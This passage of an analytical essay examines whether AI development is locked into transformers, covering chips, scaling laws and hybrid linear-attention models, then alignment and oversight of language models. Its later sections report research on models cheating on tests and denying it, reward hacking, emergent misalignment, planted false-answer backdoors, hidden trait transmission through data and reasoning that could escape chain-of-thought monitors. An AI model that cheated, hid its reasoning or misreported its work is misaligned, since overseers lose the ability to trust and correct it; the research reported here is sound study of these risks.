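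Popularity didn't make functions more portable. Mince and colleagues found that 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU, although they had expected the most used functions to work best across chips because developers had most reason to support them. JAX did well on both chips, probably because Google wrote it to work with the TPU's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for that chip. Good early engineering seems to have helped more than having many users.

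The figures are also old, since Mince and colleagues tested a 2022 version of PyTorch and the next major version added its own compiler. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and now sells TPU systems to other companies, so a large developer can evidently do without Nvidia. But a university group with three programmers can't spend months rewriting functions before it finds out whether an idea works. The software barrier therefore most affects the people who are likely to try something unusual.

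### Researchers

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the variety of topics in AI papers posted online. Variety increased as deep learning spread to new uses, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies concentrated on the hardware and infrastructure for scaling up deep learning, and focused less on health and ethics. Other researchers cited company papers more often than academic ones, even on the same topics. Smaller universities seemed to be preserving some of the variety.

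This fits the lock-in explanation, but it also fits a field that had found a good method and was improving it. The study ends before ChatGPT's release and would be hard to repeat now because leading laboratories publish less of their work.

The way researchers are trained and hired could narrow the field further. Students need experience that employers want, and academics can't test ideas at large scale without expensive chips. In her talk *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, Hooker (2026) argues that concentrated computing power and narrow career paths restrict who can take part in frontier research.

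Some prominent researchers have moved toward alternatives. Besides LeCun and Silver, Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to found Core Automation, which wants to build models that go on learning after training. Large companies also hire for this work. Meta recruited Tim Brooks from DeepMind, where he was leading work on models that simulate the world. But famous researchers can raise money on their reputations, so their moves are weak evidence about whether a new graduate could do the same. Much of what that graduate learns, such as how to prepare data and keep thousands of chips working together, would still be useful if the industry changed architecture.

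### Predictable results

Scaling laws make large investments easier to justify. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats them as a way of dividing compute between a larger network and more data. A training run takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A DeepMind study from 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model it produced, recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing D with 20N gives C ≈ 120N², so a hundred times the compute pays for a network ten times larger and ten times the data. For a budget of 10^25 operations, the rule suggests about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

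Nobody has such a rule for a new design until someone trains it at several sizes. If a company wants to spend $1 billion on the final run and first does trial runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that cost, the trials would cost $111 million. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up that had raised $1 billion would be spending more than a tenth of its money.

The trials can also mislead, because some techniques help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In its invented example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in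 operations, it would be about 1.4 at 10^21. A researcher who ran only the 10^20 trial might give up, but would notice the improvement after running another at 10^21. New designs therefore need more trials than familiar ones, because nobody knows how their advantages will change with scale.

### Signs that the industry can change course

Some of the growth in compute has already moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and to inference, which means running a finished model. In July 2025 the AI company xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in its Grok 4 model. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the two combined, expanding it added little to the total. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies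 the total by 5.5.

Developers can also let a model work longer on each task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks this has probably sped up progress, and that some models now keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. Both changes made pretraining a smaller share of developers' spending.

Investors are also funding people who want to go further. LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, and World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion, the publication Transformer reports. All three raised the money in 2026. Odyssey has raised $310 million, and Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit logical rules, has raised $13.5 million. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect such investors to appear if people were neglecting a better technology.

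The three largest of these laboratories have roughly $3 billion in funding. The incumbents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are together spending about $2 billion a day in 2026, so they spend that much in a day and a half. Etched, whose chips mostly run existing kinds of model, had raised about $1.8 billion by August.

Much of the incumbents' equipment serves customers, while a new laboratory can spend nearly all its money on research. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million. A laboratory with $1 billion could spend half of it on about 36 such runs. That is enough to test several designs seriously, but not to match years of improvements to the transformer or to pay for the largest training runs.

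The incumbents are also exploring alternatives. DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are working on models that simulate environments. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that general human-level AI still needs one or two big new ideas. General Electric and Westinghouse mainly subsidised the reactor design they already knew, whereas the large AI companies can cheaply fund work on several possible successors to their current approach.

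### Is scaling losing force?

Hooker has extended her argument from chips to scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) asks whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that extra size brings less reliable gains than it used to. According to the blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she points out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, and that small models on a public leaderboard have increasingly beaten older, larger ones. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that performance on actual tasks is harder to forecast.

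By 2026 Sara Hooker had founded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million to build models that adapt to a task without changing their weights. She said most laboratories wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture" (Kahn 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*).

The comparison with Falcon is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. By the formula above, Falcon took about five times as much compute. Llama 3's better performance shows that data and technique can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but both models were transformers that learned to predict the next token. A fair test of scale would keep Llama 3's data and technique, add compute, and measure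 whether the model improved.

Scaling has improved models so far. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls the gains over the preceding five years very impressive, even though the underlying measure improves slowly. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra suggests that pretraining still helps.

A shortage of text may not stop pretraining either. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed while they trained larger networks, repeated the data, and combined the predictions of several networks. With suitable settings, the loss kept falling as they added compute, while older recipes got worse. They calculate that with 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, it would be best to use about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule recommends. That is a long extrapolation, since they tested their settings only up to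 16 times the compute used to derive them.

Hooker is probably right that the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's ability, and that spending money on data and technique often helps more. But that doesn't mean compute has stopped helping. If it does stop, the incumbents' chips will give them less of an advantage and alternatives will be easier to start. Until then, an alternative has to use large amounts of compute well.

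### AI that does research

AI systems that do research could make neglected designs much cheaper to explore. Missing code accounted for over 60% of the failures that Mince and colleagues found in TensorFlow and JAX, and programming agents could write much of it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest using AI to search for new chips and algorithms together, so that each suits the other. Adaption Labs' AutoScientist system automates the training of models, and Hooker hopes it will let more people take part.

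Chip design may be getting easier too. 华尔街见闻 reports that an unemployed engineer spent six months studying Taalas's patents and wrote a compiler of about 7,000 lines that turns a language model into a circuit design. He expects the design to run at 40,000 tokens a second, but he hasn't been able to pay for a chip to test it.

Even if agents make research labour cheaper, experiments still need expensive compute. If a new architecture needs $10 million of labour and $10 million of compute, agents that cut the labour cost by 90% reduce the total from $20 million to $11 million. Compute then makes up 91% of the cost, and the incumbents have most of the compute. The incumbents can also use the same agents to improve the transformer, so automation doesn't by itself narrow the gap between the transformer and its alternatives.

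Incumbents will probably direct their agents towards familiar designs first. A company can add a modified attention layer to its next large run and learn within months whether it helps. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which lets them catch techniques that help only at large scale. A strange design that has to succeed in small experiments first doesn't get that large-scale test. Transformer adds that language models may become generally intelligent before any other approach can overtake them, especially if they help to improve their own successors.

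I expect automation to weaken the software barrier first and the hardware barrier last. Whether automated researchers explore alternatives far from current methods depends on what their owners ask for. Cowan's argument about reactors applies here, because a company that tries an unpromising design pays the whole cost, while its competitors also learn from the result. Governments or charities could pay for such trials, and automated researchers would make each one cheaper.

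### What is entrenched, layer by layer

Chips are the most entrenched layer. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on processors that multiply matrices, and Extropic adapted its unusual hardware to existing models. The industry is committed to this type of processor more than to any one manufacturer, since Google can train leading models without Nvidia. A design that can't use matrix multiplication efficiently would have to be much better to attract customers.

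The transformer is less secure. Its advantages are years of tuning and a well-tested scaling law, and a new architecture that runs on the same chips only has to overcome those. Etched decided to support several architectures, which suggests that even specialists in running transformers expect some change.

Next-token prediction depends more on data than on equipment. Text already exists in huge quantities, while models of the physical world need recordings that are much harder to collect. *Transformer* reports that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. A developer could change the training objective and keep the same computers, but might have to pay for new data.

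The training recipe is the easiest layer to change, as the rapid growth of reinforcement learning has shown.

The preference for one big general model rests partly on ordinary economies of scale. A training run that costs $1 billion comes to $1 per person if a billion people use the model, but $1,000 per person if a million do. But a firm that finds a small model good enough for sorting its invoices can move just that task to it and keep the savings, whatever everyone else does.

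## Hybrid models that replace most attention layers

Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are hybrids, which keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with layers whose memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. Their adoption is direct evidence that years of tuning have not locked developers into the transformer. A hybrid runs on the same chips as a transformer and learns from the same data, so a developer can try one without rebuilding anything else.

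### The cost of looking back

An attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys matched best. Researchers call this full or softmax attention. Processing a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. The layer must also store every key and value in a cache, which grows with each token.

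A linear-attention layer keeps one table of numbers, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, work in much the same way. Both are recurrent, meaning that each state is computed from the one before. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, give the update for Mamba-2, the second version of Mamba:

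h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

Here h is the state and x_t is the input from the current token. B_t controls how the layer writes that input into the state, and a_t, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state it keeps. The layer calculates both B_t and a_t from the current token, so it can learn to keep a name and discard a comma. If a_t stays at 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 35% after ten more tokens. At 0.999, shrinking that much takes about 1,050 tokens. To produce an output, the layer multiplies the state by another quantity, C_t, which acts like a query in attention.

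An attention layer has many parallel heads, and a typical head uses lists of 128 numbers. With full attention, a head needs 128 multiplications to score each earlier token and 128 more to add that token's value. With linear attention, it needs roughly 128 × 128 multiplications to write to the state and as many to read from it.

| Tokens in the text so far | Full attention, multiplications for the next token | Linear attention, multiplications for the next token |
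|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |
| 1,048,576 | 268,435,456 | 32,768 |

Linear attention therefore saves nothing on a short message, but it saves a factor of about 8,000 on a million-token one. However, its table of 16,384 numbers can't store a million tokens exactly.

### An equal test

A fair comparison of network architectures is affordable, though nobody gave rival reactor designs equal development. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained three models at Nvidia: a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid. Each had about 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same settings. By the usual formula for training compute, one such run takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which costs around $240,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

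Half of the hybrid's 56 layers process each token separately, as similar layers do in any transformer. The other 28 carry information between tokens, and only 4 of these are attention layers, while 24 are Mamba-2. The team chose this mix after training small hybrids with different amounts of attention and finding that loss was lowest when attention made up about 8% of all layers.

| Score after 3.5 trillion tokens | Transformer | Pure Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
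|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| SQuAD v2, questions about a given passage | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |

The pure Mamba-2 model had a serious weakness that doesn't show in the averages. When given a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, it began to fail once the list passed about 500 tokens, and longer training didn't help. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba-2's wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, as one would expect from a compressed memory. Four attention layers were enough to fix the problem. A version of the hybrid adapted to long texts found the right number in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens, although long-context hybrids still had trouble with three tasks that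 combined several documents.

The results also depended on the length of training. Pure Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the transformer on MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens, but only 1.4 points behind after 3.5 trillion. The hybrid overtook the transformer on MMLU after about 1.5 trillion tokens. A laboratory that stopped at 1 trillion would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as would someone who compared Arthur's two technologies after ten adoptions of each.

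Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate tokens up to eight times faster than the transformer on long texts and about as fast on short ones. They did not measure this speed-up.

There is also a theoretical reason to mix recurrent and attention layers. Recurrent layers track a changing state, while attention recalls exact details. *Chimera*, which describes a hybrid for generating images, cites an analysis of artificial sequence problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

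### From side project to flagship

The Nvidia comparison used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, so it left open whether hybrids would work at the frontier. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi Linear*, which reported that a 48-billion-parameter hybrid beat full attention in matched tests, including tests of reinforcement learning. Nine months later the company released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Alibaba also tested a hybrid first, in Qwen3-Next, and then made it the basis of its main series with Qwen3.5.

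Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists how many layers of each kind each model has. The table leaves out layers that process each token separately.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Recurrent layers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | February | 397 billion | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | 550 billion | 48 of 60 | 80% |
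| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 69 of 93 | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320 billion | 34 of 45 | 76% |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October | 560 billion | 63 of 72 | 88% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 2.8 trillion | 69 of 93 | 74% |

The leading hybrids have replaced between three-quarters and seven-eighths of their attention layers. In Kimi K3, the 24 attention layers that remain need about 27 gigabytes of cache for a million-token text. If all 93 layers were the same kind, the cache would take about 105 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro also limits the remaining 24 layers to a selection of up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, instead of all of them.

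Moonshot's published scores for K3 show no obvious penalty on long texts. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 74.7 for K3, 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23.4, well below Sol's 32.3. These models differ in data, compute and post-training as well as architecture, so the scores can't show which layers are better, but they do show that a hybrid can come close to the best closed models of its time.

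Many developers have kept attention throughout. Of the 138 entries in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 32 use recurrent layers, including one with no attention at all. The list includes old models and several versions of some models, so it doesn't measure market share. Another 46 entries, including Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open, use sliding windows, in which some layers attend only to the most recent tokens. DeepSeek compresses its cache instead. Raschka estimates that the part of the cache that grows with the length of the text takes 9.6 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with 27 in Kimi K3. Transformers have thus become more efficient on long texts too, which makes hybrids less necessary.

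Some developers have switched back from hybrids. MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model and dropped it in M2, as Lynskey notes in *Linear-Attention Hybrids*. GLM-5.4, released three months after the hybrid GLM-5.3-Flash, uses only attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the layers in their leading models, so all of this evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Why switching was cheap

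Hybrids changed one part of the system and remained compatible with the rest. Older recurrent networks had to work through training text one token at a time, which left most of a graphics processor idle. Mamba's update is simple enough for the chip to combine many steps at once. Mamba-2 simplified it further by making a_t a single number, which according to Wang and Reid made training two to eight times faster. In the Nvidia experiment, the hybrid used 29.9% of the chips' theoretical peak, compared with 30.7% for the transformer. Recurrent layers became competitive only after their designers adapted them to the dominant chips, which fits Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery.

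Hybrid models use the same data, next-token objective and training recipe as standard transformers. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, then applied fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on the outputs of other models), according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Customers also get the same product, a model that takes in text and returns text.

A developer may not have to repeat pretraining to get a hybrid. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) concerns methods that convert a trained transformer into one. The developer decides how many full-attention layers to keep, then chooses which ones. For a 60-layer model that keeps 15, there are about 53 trillion possible combinations, so the developer needs an efficient way to choose.

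The main new work was in software. Moonshot had to write low-level GPU programs to make its linear-attention layer fast enough for a model of K3's size, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot then published the code. The Korean company Upstage and the developers of Ling and GLM have used the same kind of layer, so linear attention is starting to benefit from increasing returns too.

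This is good evidence that attention layers are not locked in. Each developer could switch alone and keep the savings, and several did so within about two years of the Nvidia comparison. But the result doesn't extend to designs that need different chips or data. Developers also haven't shown that they can do without attention entirely, since every model in the table keeps some.

### Looking inside a hybrid

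Developers adopted hybrids to save time and memory, so any effect on alignment or oversight is a by-product. The training data and post-training are unchanged, so there is little reason to expect different goals. Kimi K3 still writes out readable reasoning before answering. The recurrent layers might let a model keep track of more without writing it down. Researchers could test this by comparing hybrids with matched transformers on tasks without written reasoning.

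Interpretability is where the architecture matters most. In a transformer, attention scores show directly which earlier tokens a layer drew on, while Mamba has no such scores, as *LaTIM* (2025) points out. Researchers can recover something similar by writing out the recurrence:

h_t = B_t x_t + a_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + a_t a_(t−1) B_(t−2) x_(t−2) + …

The influence of the token two places back on the current output is then C_t × a_t × a_(t−1) × B_(t−2), which works like an attention score. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) used this approach to apply transformer tools to Mamba, but the approach produced about a thousand times as many score tables as a transformer has. LaTIM breaks the calculation down further to show each token's contribution.

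Other tools don't depend on attention scores. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. One was steering, in which researchers calculate the average difference in a network's internal numbers between examples that do and don't show a behaviour, then add that difference while the network runs. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 20 in a transformer of similar size and training. It had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. The team could also steer the recurrent models through their state, which a transformer doesn't have, but combining the two methods increased the effect only slightly.

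The second tool, the tuned lens, translates the numbers at each layer into a guess at the next token. It worked on the recurrent models much as it does on transformers, with the guesses improving from layer to layer.

The third test is the most relevant to oversight. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to give false answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, on prompts that mentioned Alice instead. Even on Bob's prompts with harder questions than those used in training, the best probes ranked true cases above false ones more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for Mamba were similar to those for the transformer.

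These were small models with no attention layers, and the team deliberately left hybrids out. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also found that tools for tracing a behaviour to particular components work well, though the model tested had only 370 million parameters.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the recurrent layers help build the query and the attention layers then perform the lookup. This suggests a new difficulty, because someone who reads only the attention scores can see what the model retrieved but may miss why. In larger models, several blocks of layers help build the query, which makes the process harder to trace.

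On this evidence, most interpretability tools transfer to hybrids, though steering is somewhat weaker and tracing where information came from takes more work. That makes hybrids modestly harder to interpret, but it is little evidence about whether overseers would catch fewer dangerous actions. To find out, researchers could plant the same hidden behaviour in a hybrid and a matched transformer and compare how often they detect it in each. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models would suit this experiment, but the company released the weights of only the hybrid and the pure Mamba-2 model, so someone would have to train the transformer again.

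## How far pretrained language models can be aligned and overseen

Anyone who says another kind of AI would be easier to align is comparing it with pretrained language models, the systems alignment researchers know best. Training on human writing gives these models a working knowledge of what people value, and they do much of their reasoning in words people can read. But researchers can explain little of what happens inside them, and a little further training can change their behaviour in ways nobody intended.

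### Values learned from text

A network that learns to predict human writing has to learn a lot about human norms. It can't continue an advice column or a court judgment well without some grasp of what the writer would consider kind, rude or criminal. Adam Marblestone thinks that models also absorb fairly ordinary values this way. He told the publication Transformer that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by building its products on language models rather than on agents that learn only from rewards.

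*The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models learn to talk, and learn what people value, long before they are capable enough to seize power, so developers can work on aligning a system that already understands them. Developers also don't have to define good behaviour formally. Instead of writing a definition of respect for privacy that anticipates every case, they can train the model on examples of respectful answers and rely on it to generalise. The risk is that the model learns a different pattern from the one they intended.

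The essay also suggests asking a model during training whether it is acquiring bad drives, which helps only if the model answers honestly. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Models can evidently learn from human writing what cheating is without learning to avoid it.

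One reason is that pretraining teaches a network to predict cruel and dishonest writers as well as decent ones. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "mixture of personas", any of which the right prompt can bring out. The paper treats later alignment training as a superficial fix, and the experiments described next give that view some support.

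### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, even harmless ones such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. It did not appear when the team trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

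Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured the effect in a much smaller Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and a third on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Each copy then answered each of 168 prompts on other subjects eight times, and another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, the second threshold being there to exclude gibberish. Most answers remained acceptable, but the medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

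Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give such advice and then acts as that character in every context. This fits the educational control, in which the same code did not reflect badly on its author. Another is that fine-tuning overwrites the earlier safety training, and the model reverts to behavior learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned models with the pretrained networks they came from, question by question. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.30 on the two larger sets of questions, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. They should have been much more similar if fine-tuning had merely erased the safety training. Erasure may still explain some of the misalignment,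 though. The team also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more.

Emergent misalignment weakens the case for human text as a source of values, because it shows that training a model for one narrow job can damage its conduct in general. But if bad behaviours tend to occur together, developers may also be able to remove several of them at once. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes Anthropic research on reward hacking, which is when a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Measures that reduced reward hacking also reduced deception and sabotage.

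### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can move a model away from the values in its pretraining text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims can conflict, because a model that reward hacks without being detected receives as much reward as one that solves the problem.

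When post-training relied on people's ratings, models learned almost entirely from material that people had written or judged. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this isn't true of automatic rewards for correct results. The advantage Marblestone describes should therefore shrink as developers spend more on such rewards. It needn't disappear, though, since OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train GPT-6 Astra, which never went beyond the authorised target in the company's hacking test. The UK institute did find cheating, but nobody tested the same models without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether that training caused the cheating.

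### Choosing what a model reads

Developers usually leave alignment to post-training, but they can also change the pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology would keep a model ignorant of it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched every document for terms on a warning list and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining documents. In one version of the filter, the team discarded the rest. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used for training.

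The team measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46% of them right, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a version of the test that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not affect their general knowledge.

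The filter's main advantage was that its effects were hard to undo. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. A model that reasons much better than these small ones might also work out some of the missing facts.

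Filtering of this kind limits what a model can do but doesn't change its goals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also trained models from scratch, but to study goals. They suspected that models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

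The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The team left the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

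| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time. So the model trained on ordinary text had little overall preference for good conduct, and stories about misaligned AI brought it to about the level of guessing. Stories about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations the team had held back. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because a model that has read nothing about such dilemmas has no pattern to follow.

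All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included good stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model whose pretraining included bad stories also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that unwanted behaviour may be easier to train away when the pretraining data contains many examples of it.

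The alignment tax was modest on average, with scores on seven tests of general ability falling by 2 to 4 percentage points, but adding the good stories throughout training lowered scores on two of the tests by 11 points. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The larger doubt is whether the results would carry over from the scenarios to real work, because choosing the right option in a short quiz is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The post-training was also simpler than a leading laboratory's, with no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The team also found that the good stories didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

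Aydin and colleagues would go much further and build values into the text from the first token. They propose rewriting the training data as the experiences of a single narrator, so that a model would encounter *Moby Dick* as a book it was reading, perhaps with a teacher to discuss it. They compare today's practice to adding safety devices to early nuclear reactors, which were inherently unsafe, and want an equivalent of the later reactors that were safe by design. They have not tested the proposal. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that starting so early may be unnecessary. Their finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when they added the good stories only in the last 1% of training before post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories ran all the way through. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing network without repeating pretraining.

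Filtering training data for bad content can also fail to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any list containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining lists could still become misaligned. This is a particular concern for developers who use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

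### Reasoning in words

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), overseers mainly audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The model's chain of thought helps with all three tasks. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a model that was deceived by a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to". An automatic monitor can flag such passages before the model acts.

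Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful reasoning in the text. The first is the structure of the transformer. As the network processes a token, information moves up through the layers, and it can get back to the lower layers only through a token the network has written. Suppose a network has 60 layers and each can perform one step of an argument. If a problem needs 600 steps in succession, the reasoning has to pass through written text at least nine times. For hard enough problems, then, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

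This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, since a network could in principle use words with different meanings than people do. Korbak and colleagues think current models use words much as people do because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to do so. The models' readable reasoning, like their knowledge of human values, therefore comes partly from the pretraining data.

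The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because training can change a tendency more easily than a structural limit. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write something other than the reasoning that led to its answer. Large amounts of reinforcement learning may make its language drift from ordinary English. Latent reasoning, which takes place in the network's internal numbers, would remove the need for words.

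*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separately tracking legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the chain of thought, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains. A chain of thought may be legible and still leave out the important part. Another language model can score both properties using little compute.

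*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, which makes visible reasoning a less complete guide to what a model is doing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing anything down. Scaling pretraining therefore weakens one of its main safety advantages, and an alternative that looks less readable than the language models of 2025 may compare better with those of 2027.

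Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. However, such training can only strengthen a model's tendency to write its reasoning down, because nothing in the transformer's structure forces it to do so on tasks it can already do without written reasoning.

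### How much interpretability explains

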